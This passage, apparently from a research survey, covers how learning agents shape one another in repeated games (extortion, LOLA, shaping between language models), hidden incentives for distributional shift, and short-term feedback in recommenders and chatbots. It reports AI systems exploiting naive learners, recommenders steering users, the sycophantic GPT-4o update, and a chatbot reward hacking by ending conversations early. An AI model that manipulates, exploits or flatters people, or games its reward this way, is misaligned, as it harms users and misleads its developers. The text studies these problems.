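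Extortion can also backfire when T + S is less than 2P. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages −0.52 against win-stay, lose-shift, while its partner averages −0.17. Both do worse than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, and the extortioner loses about three times as much as its partner because the factor multiplies losses as well as gains.

### A learning rule that counts the partner's payoff

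McAvoy and colleagues simulated the donation game, with b = 2 and c = 1, between two players who are both still learning. Each player starts with a random strategy that bases each move on the previous round. From time to time, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if it would earn more against the partner's current strategy. Of 100,000 simulated pairs of selfish learners, only about 6% ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority settled on mutual defection.

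McAvoy and colleagues then gave one player a rule with two aims. When the two players' payoffs are close, this player usually adopts changes that raise their sum. When the payoffs are far apart, it usually adopts changes that reduce the difference. With one such player, most pairs ended up cooperating, even though the partner was still selfish.

The rule works because it changes what is profitable for the partner. When both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the player looks for a higher total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the partner exploits this, their payoffs diverge and the player becomes less likely to cooperate with a defector. The player's strategy eventually makes cooperation the partner's best reply, and the selfish partner learns to cooperate. Pairs of selfish learners that started out always defecting continued to do so.

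The player needs to aim for both a high total payoff and equality. If it aims only for a high total, it tends to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner defects. If it aims only for equality, both players get equal but low payoffs. Combining equality with selfishness works about as badly as selfishness alone.

Whether such a rule can spread depends on how soon players judge it. McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules compete according to their payoffs after a given number of learning steps:

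| Learning steps before players judge a rule | Which rule spreads |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning |
| About 20 to 60 | Either, depending on which is common at first |
| More than about 60 | The fairness-and-efficiency rule |

The fairness-and-efficiency rule lowers its user's payoff early on, because the partner has not yet learned to cooperate. Selfish learning therefore wins if learning rules evolve about as fast as strategies, but loses if learning rules evolve much more slowly. Players who judge a learning rule too early make a similar mistake to those who judge the strategy tit-for-tat by its last payoff.

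The result does not hold in every game, since selfish learning can survive where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unequally. In the stag hunt, two players who both use the fairness-and-efficiency rule can still get stuck hunting hares, because neither can raise the total alone. The rule also requires a player to know the partner's payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues compared it with only a few alternatives.

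### Anticipating the partner's next update

The fairness-and-efficiency rule influences a partner's learning without predicting it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, usually called LOLA, that makes the prediction explicit. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

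V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next to increase V₂. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy partly for its effect on the partner's learning.

A simplified donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 shows the difference. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent cooperates with probability x after the partner cooperates and never after it defects. On average the agent earns 2y − xy and the partner earns 2xy − y. A higher x lowers the agent's payoff, so a naive agent learns to reciprocate less and less. But the partner gains from cooperating only if x is above 1/2, so once x falls below 1/2, the partner learns to defect.

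A LOLA agent weighs both effects. At x = y = 1/2, raising x directly lowers its payoff at a rate of 0.5. Raising x also makes the partner's next step more cooperative, which adds 3η, where η is the size of the partner's learning steps. The agent therefore becomes more reciprocal if η is above 1/6. Below that, the partner learns too slowly for one learning step to offset the immediate loss.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who averaged −1.99.

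LOLA needs to know the partner's policy. In a coin-collecting game, agents that knew it exactly picked up coins of their own colour (the cooperative choice) about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate it from the partner's behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

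An agent can try to correct this by assuming that its partner uses LOLA too. But in tests by Foerster and colleagues, an agent that did this averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, which averaged −1.14. Two ordinary LOLA agents did better, averaging −1.04 each.

### From extortion to cooperation

Two agents that each try to steer naive partners would do badly against each other if their strategies were fixed. If two extortioners both use a factor of 3, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how cooperation can still develop if the extortioners keep learning.

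Meulemans and colleagues used the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Learning-aware agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from constant defection. When two of these extortioners were then trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner's strategy rewards its partner for cooperating more, so two extortioners that can both learn push each other towards cooperation.

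Learning-aware agents trained only with each other from the start remain stuck in mutual defection. They do not see a partner learn from one game to the next, so they get no evidence that reciprocity could change its behaviour. In a mixed group, they get this evidence from naive learners, which gives them a reason to switch from defection to extortion. When learning-aware agents then play each other, they move from extortion to cooperation.

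This account also explains a weakness of LOLA. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents predict only a few of the partner's learning steps, the agents cooperated, but their payoffs fell when they predicted many. LOLA falsely assumes that the partner is a naive learner, and longer predictions rely more heavily on that assumption. For a few steps, the predicted partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to steer the agent. As the prediction gets longer, the predicted partner gives in to extortion, so the agent learns only to extort. Two such agents try to extort each other, and both earn little. Adding an ordinary naive-learning term to the update improved the results.

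For larger neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues developed a training method that relies on observing the partner's learning instead of calculating it. A naive partner typically learns from a batch of parallel games. An action in one game has only a small effect on the partner's update, but the update affects play in every later game of the batch. The method therefore credits an action with later rewards across the whole batch. Agents trained this way in a mixed group cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Agents trained with an earlier method, which gave too much weight to the current game, ended up defecting.

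The trained agents first encouraged naive partners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the training sequence, when there was little learning left to influence. This resembles defection in the last round of a game, but on the slower time scale of learning.

### Working out the partner during the game

The route through extortion seems to require both naive learners that update often and learning-aware agents that update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can fill both roles. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that respond to the whole history of a game. They can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights between games.

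Each prisoner's dilemma lasted 100 rounds. The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told who their partner was, and they learned to cooperate with one another. They did so both with a standard reinforcement learning method and with a new one that also predicts how the game will continue.

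Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the set-up at a time. Agents ended in mutual defection when they played only against other learning agents, and also when they received their partner's identity or exact strategy at the start of each game. An agent with this information does not need to work out how its partner behaves, so it has less reason to adapt during the game, and its partner has less opportunity to influence it.

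Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and respond well to it. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then across them.

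Varied partners helped because they made the agents responsive and therefore vulnerable to extortion. The experiments do not show whether the result would hold for agents that can plan for a known ending. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a good approximation of an endless game because their networks are small. A more capable agent that knew the length might learn to defect near the end.

### Shaping between language models

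Garcia Segura and colleagues, whose two naive language models settled into mutual defection, also tested whether one model can learn to influence another's training. They used two copies of Google's small gemma-2-2b-it. One again updated its weights after each game. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five games, to increase its total payoff over all of them. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each outcome across games.

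The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment paid 4 for defecting on a cooperator and otherwise used the standard payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
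| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its partner cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally cut most of the rest. Two naive learners still ended up in mutual defection when one of them received a count of the current game's outcomes but not the longer objective.

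This outcome is more extreme than extortion. With these payoffs, an extortioner could not average more than 3.67 against a partner that earns at least 1, which any player can secure by always defecting. The partner's 0.10 therefore reflects a failure to learn. One likely reason is that it had almost stopped trying defection and so had little chance to learn that defecting gave a higher payoff, much like the Q-learners that rarely updated their estimates for untried actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the final payoffs with both models' weights fixed, so the results do not show whether the partner would have recovered with further training.

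The same method helped both models in the stag hunt, where 90% of naive pairs had settled on hunting hares. In the last game in the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper led its partner to cooperate. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this made it best for the shaper to cooperate while the partner defected. McAvoy and colleagues found the same weakness in players whose only objective was the total payoff.

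### Whether looking further ahead leads to cooperation

An agent that maximizes long-run payoff has a reason to influence what its partner learns, but whether the partner benefits depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the same outcome is best for both. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so successful influence can only harm the partner. The prisoner's dilemma allows both cooperation and exploitation, and the result depends on how well the partner learns and whether it can influence the agent in return.

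Extortion of the kind Press and Dyson describe works because each change the partner makes raises the partner's own payoff. The partner therefore ends up better off than under mutual defection, although with an unfair share. The language model that averaged 0.10 did not benefit in this way, because it failed to find a reply with a payoff of at least 1. Better exploration would protect such a learner from the worst outcomes but would not secure a fair share. For that, the learner must also be able to change the other agent's behaviour, by refusing an unfair split or by shaping that agent in return.

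The cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues observed depended on naive learners that the other agents kept exploiting. Those learners would have a reason to become learning-aware too, but if all of them did so before training began, the group would lose the variety that had led it out of defection. Weis and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed strategies as the other half of the training pool, which supply variety without being learners that anyone can exploit. Researchers have yet to show that either approach works for large language models that can also negotiate in words. The shaping experiments used one small model, two-player games and single-word moves.

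## When an agent rewarded only for the present acts for the future

Setting γ to 0 removes later rewards from a learner's objective, but the learner may still behave as if they counted. The pair of Q-learners described earlier, for example, keep cooperating at γ = 0 because they rarely explore. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested for this behavior directly in a single-player game.

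### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In each round the agent cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the previous round | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected in the previous round | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

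The agent's past self is in effect a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner's move is always the agent's last move. The rewards are those of a donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2, minus 1/2 in every round, so the threshold derived earlier, c/b, is 1/2. An agent with a discount factor γ above 1/2 should cooperate, and one with γ = 0 should defect.

Krueger and colleagues wanted the agent to defect in this test. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its situation later, which a short-sighted agent is not supposed to do. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders. A designer who rewards a recommender for accurately predicting what users will click wants better predictions, but the recommender can also raise its score by making its users more predictable. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour.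 Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads drivers to avoid crashes.

They also built a version for algorithms that only make predictions. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both is best in any single round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. This raises the learner's expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lets it lower its expected error in the next round by the first number's usual variance.

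### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

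In the game above, cooperation raises the long-run average reward, so the incentive to cooperate exists whatever the learner's discount factor γ. Setting γ to 0 is meant to hide this incentive from the learner, but the rewards stay the same, so a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it again.

A learner may defect even when the incentive is not hidden, because it has had too little training to discover the benefit of cooperating or has too little capacity to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore kept the game as simple as possible. The agent does not observe its previous move, and a single number sets its probability of cooperating, so a learner should have little trouble pursuing the incentive once it is revealed.

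### Adding an outer loop

The basic learner used REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. With γ = 0, only the reward from the same round counts. Part of that reward comes from the previous move, but the learner receives this part whichever action it now picks, so it cancels out on average. This leaves the advantage of 1/2 from defecting. As expected, the basic learners almost always ended up defecting.

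Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After every T rounds, an outer loop ranks them by their reward in the latest round, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes the learning rates at random. Between these steps, each agent learned in an inner loop that still used γ = 0.

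Agents trained with this outer loop often cooperated. Cooperation was more common in large populations (up to 1,000 learners) and when selection was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. The prediction test showed the same pattern. Basic learners predicted values near 0, while large populations under selection often gave up accuracy now for an easier task later.

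### Why selection favoured cooperation

Suppose a learner cooperates with a fixed probability p. Its own past cooperation brings it p per round on average and its present cooperation costs it p/2, so its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The average payoff rises with p, the probability of cooperating. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. REINFORCE compares two actions after the same previous move, much as external regret does. The outer loop compares whole learners, and each learner's payoff depends on its own earlier moves, so this comparison is closer to policy regret.

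The agents may have cooperated because the outer loop covers a longer period than the inner loop. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over the last T rounds. Agents again cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when the outer loop receives one reward at a time, so a longer period cannot be the only cause. The other cause is a correlation between the agent's policy and its previous move. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and its latest reward includes the benefit of having done so. As with the last-round payoffs discussed earlier, a single reward can be a fair if noisy measure of a long-run average, so selecting on the latest reward does not make selection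 short-sighted.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. The original defector gets −1/2 in the next round, and its copy gets −1/2 the round after. If the example continues with one replacement per round, copies of the cooperators replace both, and all five learners cooperate from the sixth round on.

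The same rule works against a lone cooperator among defectors, because the cooperator gets −1 in its first round and the outer loop replaces it at once. Cooperation can therefore spread more easily if some learners already cooperate often at the start, which may be another reason large and varied populations helped.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

Correlation can produce cooperation without selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues had a Q-learner with γ = 0 play the game, exploring in 10% of rounds. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

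This Q-learner keeps only two values, its average reward after cooperating and its average reward after defecting. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be −1/2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the learner would defect. But it takes its preferred action in 95% of rounds, counting random choices that happen to match. Most of its cooperative moves therefore follow cooperation, when the reward is 0, and many of its defections follow defection, when the reward is −1/2. The learner thus attributes to its present move a reward that came from its previous one.

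Exploration corrects this only for a while. Defecting during a run of cooperation gives a payoff of 1/2, which can give defecting the higher estimated value. Repeated defection then yields −1/2 per round, so the learner soon goes back to cooperating, as the pairs of Q-learners without memory did. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls the link between the estimates in such a pair "spontaneous coupling", though here the learner is coupled to its own past rather than to another learner.

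The reported values fit this account. In the cooperative runs, the values for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. If the two are equal, each equals the overall average reward, (p − 1)/2, where p is the cooperation rate, so p is 86%. In the other runs, the values were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to what a learner that defects in 95% of rounds should find.

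But the result is fragile. In a set of 30 runs that included the first five, only 10 learners cooperated most of the time. Even this required a special start, in which the game treated the agent's previous move as cooperation and the agent began with one artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect.

Cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds, though they had no proof that it would last for ever. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), a later study of two Q-learners without memory, gives reason for caution. It reports that the theory predicting lasting cycles of cooperation and defection assumes a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, and that simulations with a fixed learning rate can turn out very differently. In the same study, lowering the discount factor from 0.99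 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation over part of the range of payoffs. A low discount factor can therefore make this kind of cooperation rarer without ruling it out.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) offer a more general theory. They study problems in which the rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, as they would if someone had predicted the policy in advance. They prove that learners of the Q-learning type can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. They also show that in some problems the learner normally never settles.

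In the game against a past self, the previous move works much like a prediction of the present one, though the game is not quite of this kind. Constant defection is ratifiable, but constant cooperation is not, because an agent that always cooperates would gain 1/2 by defecting. So if the theory carries over, a Q-learner that settles must settle on defection, and the cooperative runs must be runs where the learner kept switching, as their tied values suggest.

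### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round one user visits, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts that article at the top. The user's interest in that kind of article then grows, because people tend to find repeated claims more believable. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

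Users therefore change no matter which algorithm runs the site. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop makes them change more. They compared separately trained recommenders with a population of 20 in which the outer loop replaced the least accurate with the most accurate every ten rounds. Over 20 trials, this selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users shift faster, and made users' interests shift both faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

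A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection changed their users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

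This is weaker evidence than the simple tests provide. In those tests, an agent has to give up some reward now to gain later, so it is easy to see when it does. In the recommender, the same article may be both the best prediction and the one that changes users most. The pattern also appeared only when users started out evenly spread across types and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

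Other researchers have since developed a theory of models that change the data they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) separates learning (fitting a model to the present population) from steering (moving the population to where prediction is easier). Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its last version produced, each time treating the data as fixed. If the population reacts weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved, retraining settles on a model that is the best one for the population it has created, though another model might do better on the population that it would create. Retraining alone can therefore change users a great deal without searching for changes that raise the score, but selecting among recommenders by their results adds such a search.

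### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping" as a remedy. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every round. If N is larger than the interval between selection steps, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next compares results.

In the game against a past self, each learner now inherits the previous move of another learner. Cooperating still lowers a learner's own payoff by 1/2, but it now raises the next learner's payoff by 1. The learners that do best are those that defect and happen to follow a cooperator. The change resembles switching partners after every round, which nearly eliminated cooperation among people in Duffy and Ochs's experiment.

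Rotation reduced cooperation almost to the level of the basic learners in both simple tests, and it made every Q-learner defect. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because a learner in a small population with frequent copying often follows a copy of itself and so still benefits from its own kind of behaviour.

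In the news recommender, rotation did not noticeably reduce the change in users when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. There were 20 copies and only ten rounds between selection steps, so the problem was not too few copies. Krueger and colleagues point out that the simulated audiences drift apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Rotation works best when the copies stay interchangeable, and a system that changes its users makes the copies less so. A real service would also need several audiences that do not influence one another.

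### Language models trained on fixed text

The agents in the simple tests had almost nothing to learn, and the benefit of cooperating came one round later. Whether a modern system faces a similar incentive depends on how its developers train it.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training "consequence-blind" because the model's predictions cannot change the text it sees later. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence future inputs is absent, not just hidden.

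A consequence-blind model can still prepare for later predictions. Language models reuse the results of calculations made at earlier tokens, and ordinary training adjusts those calculations to reduce later errors as well as the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured this effect in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by training a second set of models whose calculations were adjusted only to reduce the current error. The prediction error of a small model, GPT-2, rose only from 3.28 to 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. Most of what helped later predictions was therefore a by-product of making the current one. The gap between the two training methods grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Because the training text is already fixed, this preparation does not reward the model for making the text easier to predict.

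That changes once a model trains on its own output. In reinforcement learning, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, and the final reward can depend on all of them.

### Outer loops in current training

The first experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) use the single-response training described earlier. The model's answer has no effect on the next conversation in the dataset, so neither of the causes found in 2020 applies. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a move towards training on whole conversations. For agents that carry out tasks in many steps, *EPO* (2025) uses γ = 1 within a task, and every step shares the final reward.

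Krueger and colleagues asked whether an agent would sacrifice reward in one round for reward in the next. For an agent meant to be far-sighted within a task, the same question applies between tasks. The agent has an incentive to sacrifice one task for the next only if the first affects the second, for example through stored notes, a returning user, or training data that the agent wrote itself. An outer loop that selects agents on results that include these effects could then reveal that incentive.

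*AI mistake seeding*, another forum post, suggests how this might happen without population-based training. Suppose a model writes the conversations for its own next round of training, and developers keep only the responses that a judge rates highly. If the judge likes to see mistakes corrected, a style of response that makes small mistakes and corrects them could spread, because it fills later conversations with mistakes to correct. This requires the judge to penalise the mistakes less than it rewards the corrections. The post offers no evidence that this has occurred.

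How often an outer loop selects agents affects how far ahead it favours planning. In the 2020 game, frequent selection increased cooperation, but the benefit took only one round to appear. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) finds that population-based training is often too greedy, mainly because it replaces learners before slower improvements show. Frequent selection should therefore reveal incentives with quick returns but may keep those with slow returns hidden.

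Selection can also favour behaviour that is not best for any single agent. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an AI agent that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards the same choice for all copies, the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. Copies that make the other choice leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage that does this dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. A lineage grows fastest if it splits its choices, 80% for the task and 20% for the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

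Brennan and colleagues note that the exact split depends on the all-or-nothing rule and on every copy facing the same case. Population-based training is milder because it replaces only the lowest-ranked learners at each step. In both cases, each agent's reward does not by itself determine which behaviour survives.

The most direct way to find out whether the 2020 results carry over to language models would be to run the same game on them. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes such experiments but reports no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, and a model that has already been trained must be given its goal somehow. If a prompt describes the game and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. Training the model on the game with γ = 0 would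 be more informative, because any cooperation that remained would be despite rewards that favour defection. But a capable model may recognise the test if the paper was in its training data.

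## Systems trained on immediate clicks and approval

News feeds, search engines and chatbots serve the same people repeatedly, but developers often train them on signals that arrive within seconds, such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings. This gives the systems a myopic objective, even though users respond to earlier interactions by visiting less often, ignoring ads or trusting answers less.

Suppose a news app can show a reader either a sensational article or an informative one, and the reader will visit at most once more. With invented numbers:

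| First article | Chance of a click | Chance of a second visit | Expected clicks over both visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 30% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Informative | 25% | 80% | 0.49 |

The second visit is the last, so the app gets the most clicks by showing a sensational article then, whatever it showed first. The total is therefore 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.30 if it starts with the sensational article and 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.30 if it starts with the informative one. Starting with the informative article loses 0.05 clicks now and gains 0.12 later, so it is the better choice when γ is above 5/12, or about 0.42. An app trained only on immediate clicks starts with the sensational one. Readers who stay away don't lower its click rate, because the rate only counts articles shown to readers who visit.

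### How people learn to ignore ads

Google found that people who see many poor search ads gradually stop looking at them, which its researchers call "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why an ordinary A/B test, which shows version A to one random group of users and version B to another, does not isolate this effect. If B has more ads, the groups click at different rates mainly because they see different pages, and small shifts in this direct effect can hide a slow change in users' habits.

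Their first solution was to show both groups identical pages once the test was over. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. But this gave no result until the end of a test that could last months.

A second experiment, run alongside the first, tracked the change as it happened. Each day it gave version B to a new random set of browsers, which had almost always seen A until then. Comparing these with browsers that had seen B throughout, on the same day, showed the effect of long exposure to B. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

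In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind this account, Google's researchers attribute the direction of the change to the relevance of the earlier ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google adjusted its ad auction in 2011 to account for each ad's long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

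Google's researchers built a model that predicts the long-run effect of a proposed change from measurements available in a short test, and they used the prediction to score the change. The ad system itself did not need to plan ahead, because a system that maximises only its current score can serve a long-run goal if the score already accounts for long-run effects. Those effects are hard to estimate. Each long-term study took about three months, so the researchers had few examples to learn from, and they found changes to page design much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

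Three months can also be too short to measure a long-run effect. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. They divided the listeners into nine groups, played the highest group more than twice as many ads as the lowest, and kept the groups fixed for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. In a second Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

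More ads also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, so the drop in listening overstates the company's loss. And ads do not drive users away on every platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of their ads increased their time on the site by only 6%. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), a study with several authors from Facebook's owner, Meta, users who saw no ads in their feeds did not value Facebook significantly more than users who did. Pandora's results may differ because people can scroll past an ad in a feed but have to sit through one on the radio.

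### How often short tests mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. If such conflicts were common, companies that rely on short tests would keep making bad decisions. But in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This fits the earlier result that the two objectives disagree only when an action's later loss exceeds its immediate gain.

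The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, prices, or attempts to extract more money from players of online games. Sigerson and colleagues list several:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than a comparison group after three months |
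| Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. A company that counted searches as a sign of success could have mistaken the extra searches for an improvement.

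The Netflix figure covers only two months, whereas Facebook's reversal took up to two years to appear. The tests that companies run for years are also an unusual sample, because teams normally stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and keep long comparisons for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

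Companies may have little reason to wait for long-run results. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. These teams also decide which version of an algorithm to keep, so if they judge by this quarter's usage, they can reject one designed for long-run payoff.

Ranking systems can, however, learn from later behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an experiment in which the image-sharing site Pinterest trained a ranking model to predict whether users would return to items. Pinterest compared this model with its existing one for two months, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited items rose by roughly 1%, and the gain was larger over seven days than within the same day. This gain was in the behaviour the model was trained to predict, and it does not show that users were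 more satisfied.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

Users give chatbots approval as well as clicks. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. That week, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

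OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

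OpenAI's explanation of why the model changed is an inference. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, may have combined to cause the problem. The company believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. The accounts also don't show whether people would eventually have used the flattering version less, because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

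*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is a more controlled test of training on approval. It trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions from users, then compared two versions with the original on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave these reactions moderate weight received 9.7% more of them than the original, and the one that gave them the most weight received 28% more. The increase was largest in emotional conversations, such as role-play and companionship.

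The second version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Perhaps people often react warmly to a friendly goodbye. If so, the chatbot was giving up the rest of the conversation for one immediate reaction. This resembles a player defecting in the last round of a repeated game, except that the chatbot ended the game itself.

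### Ratings given after the outcome

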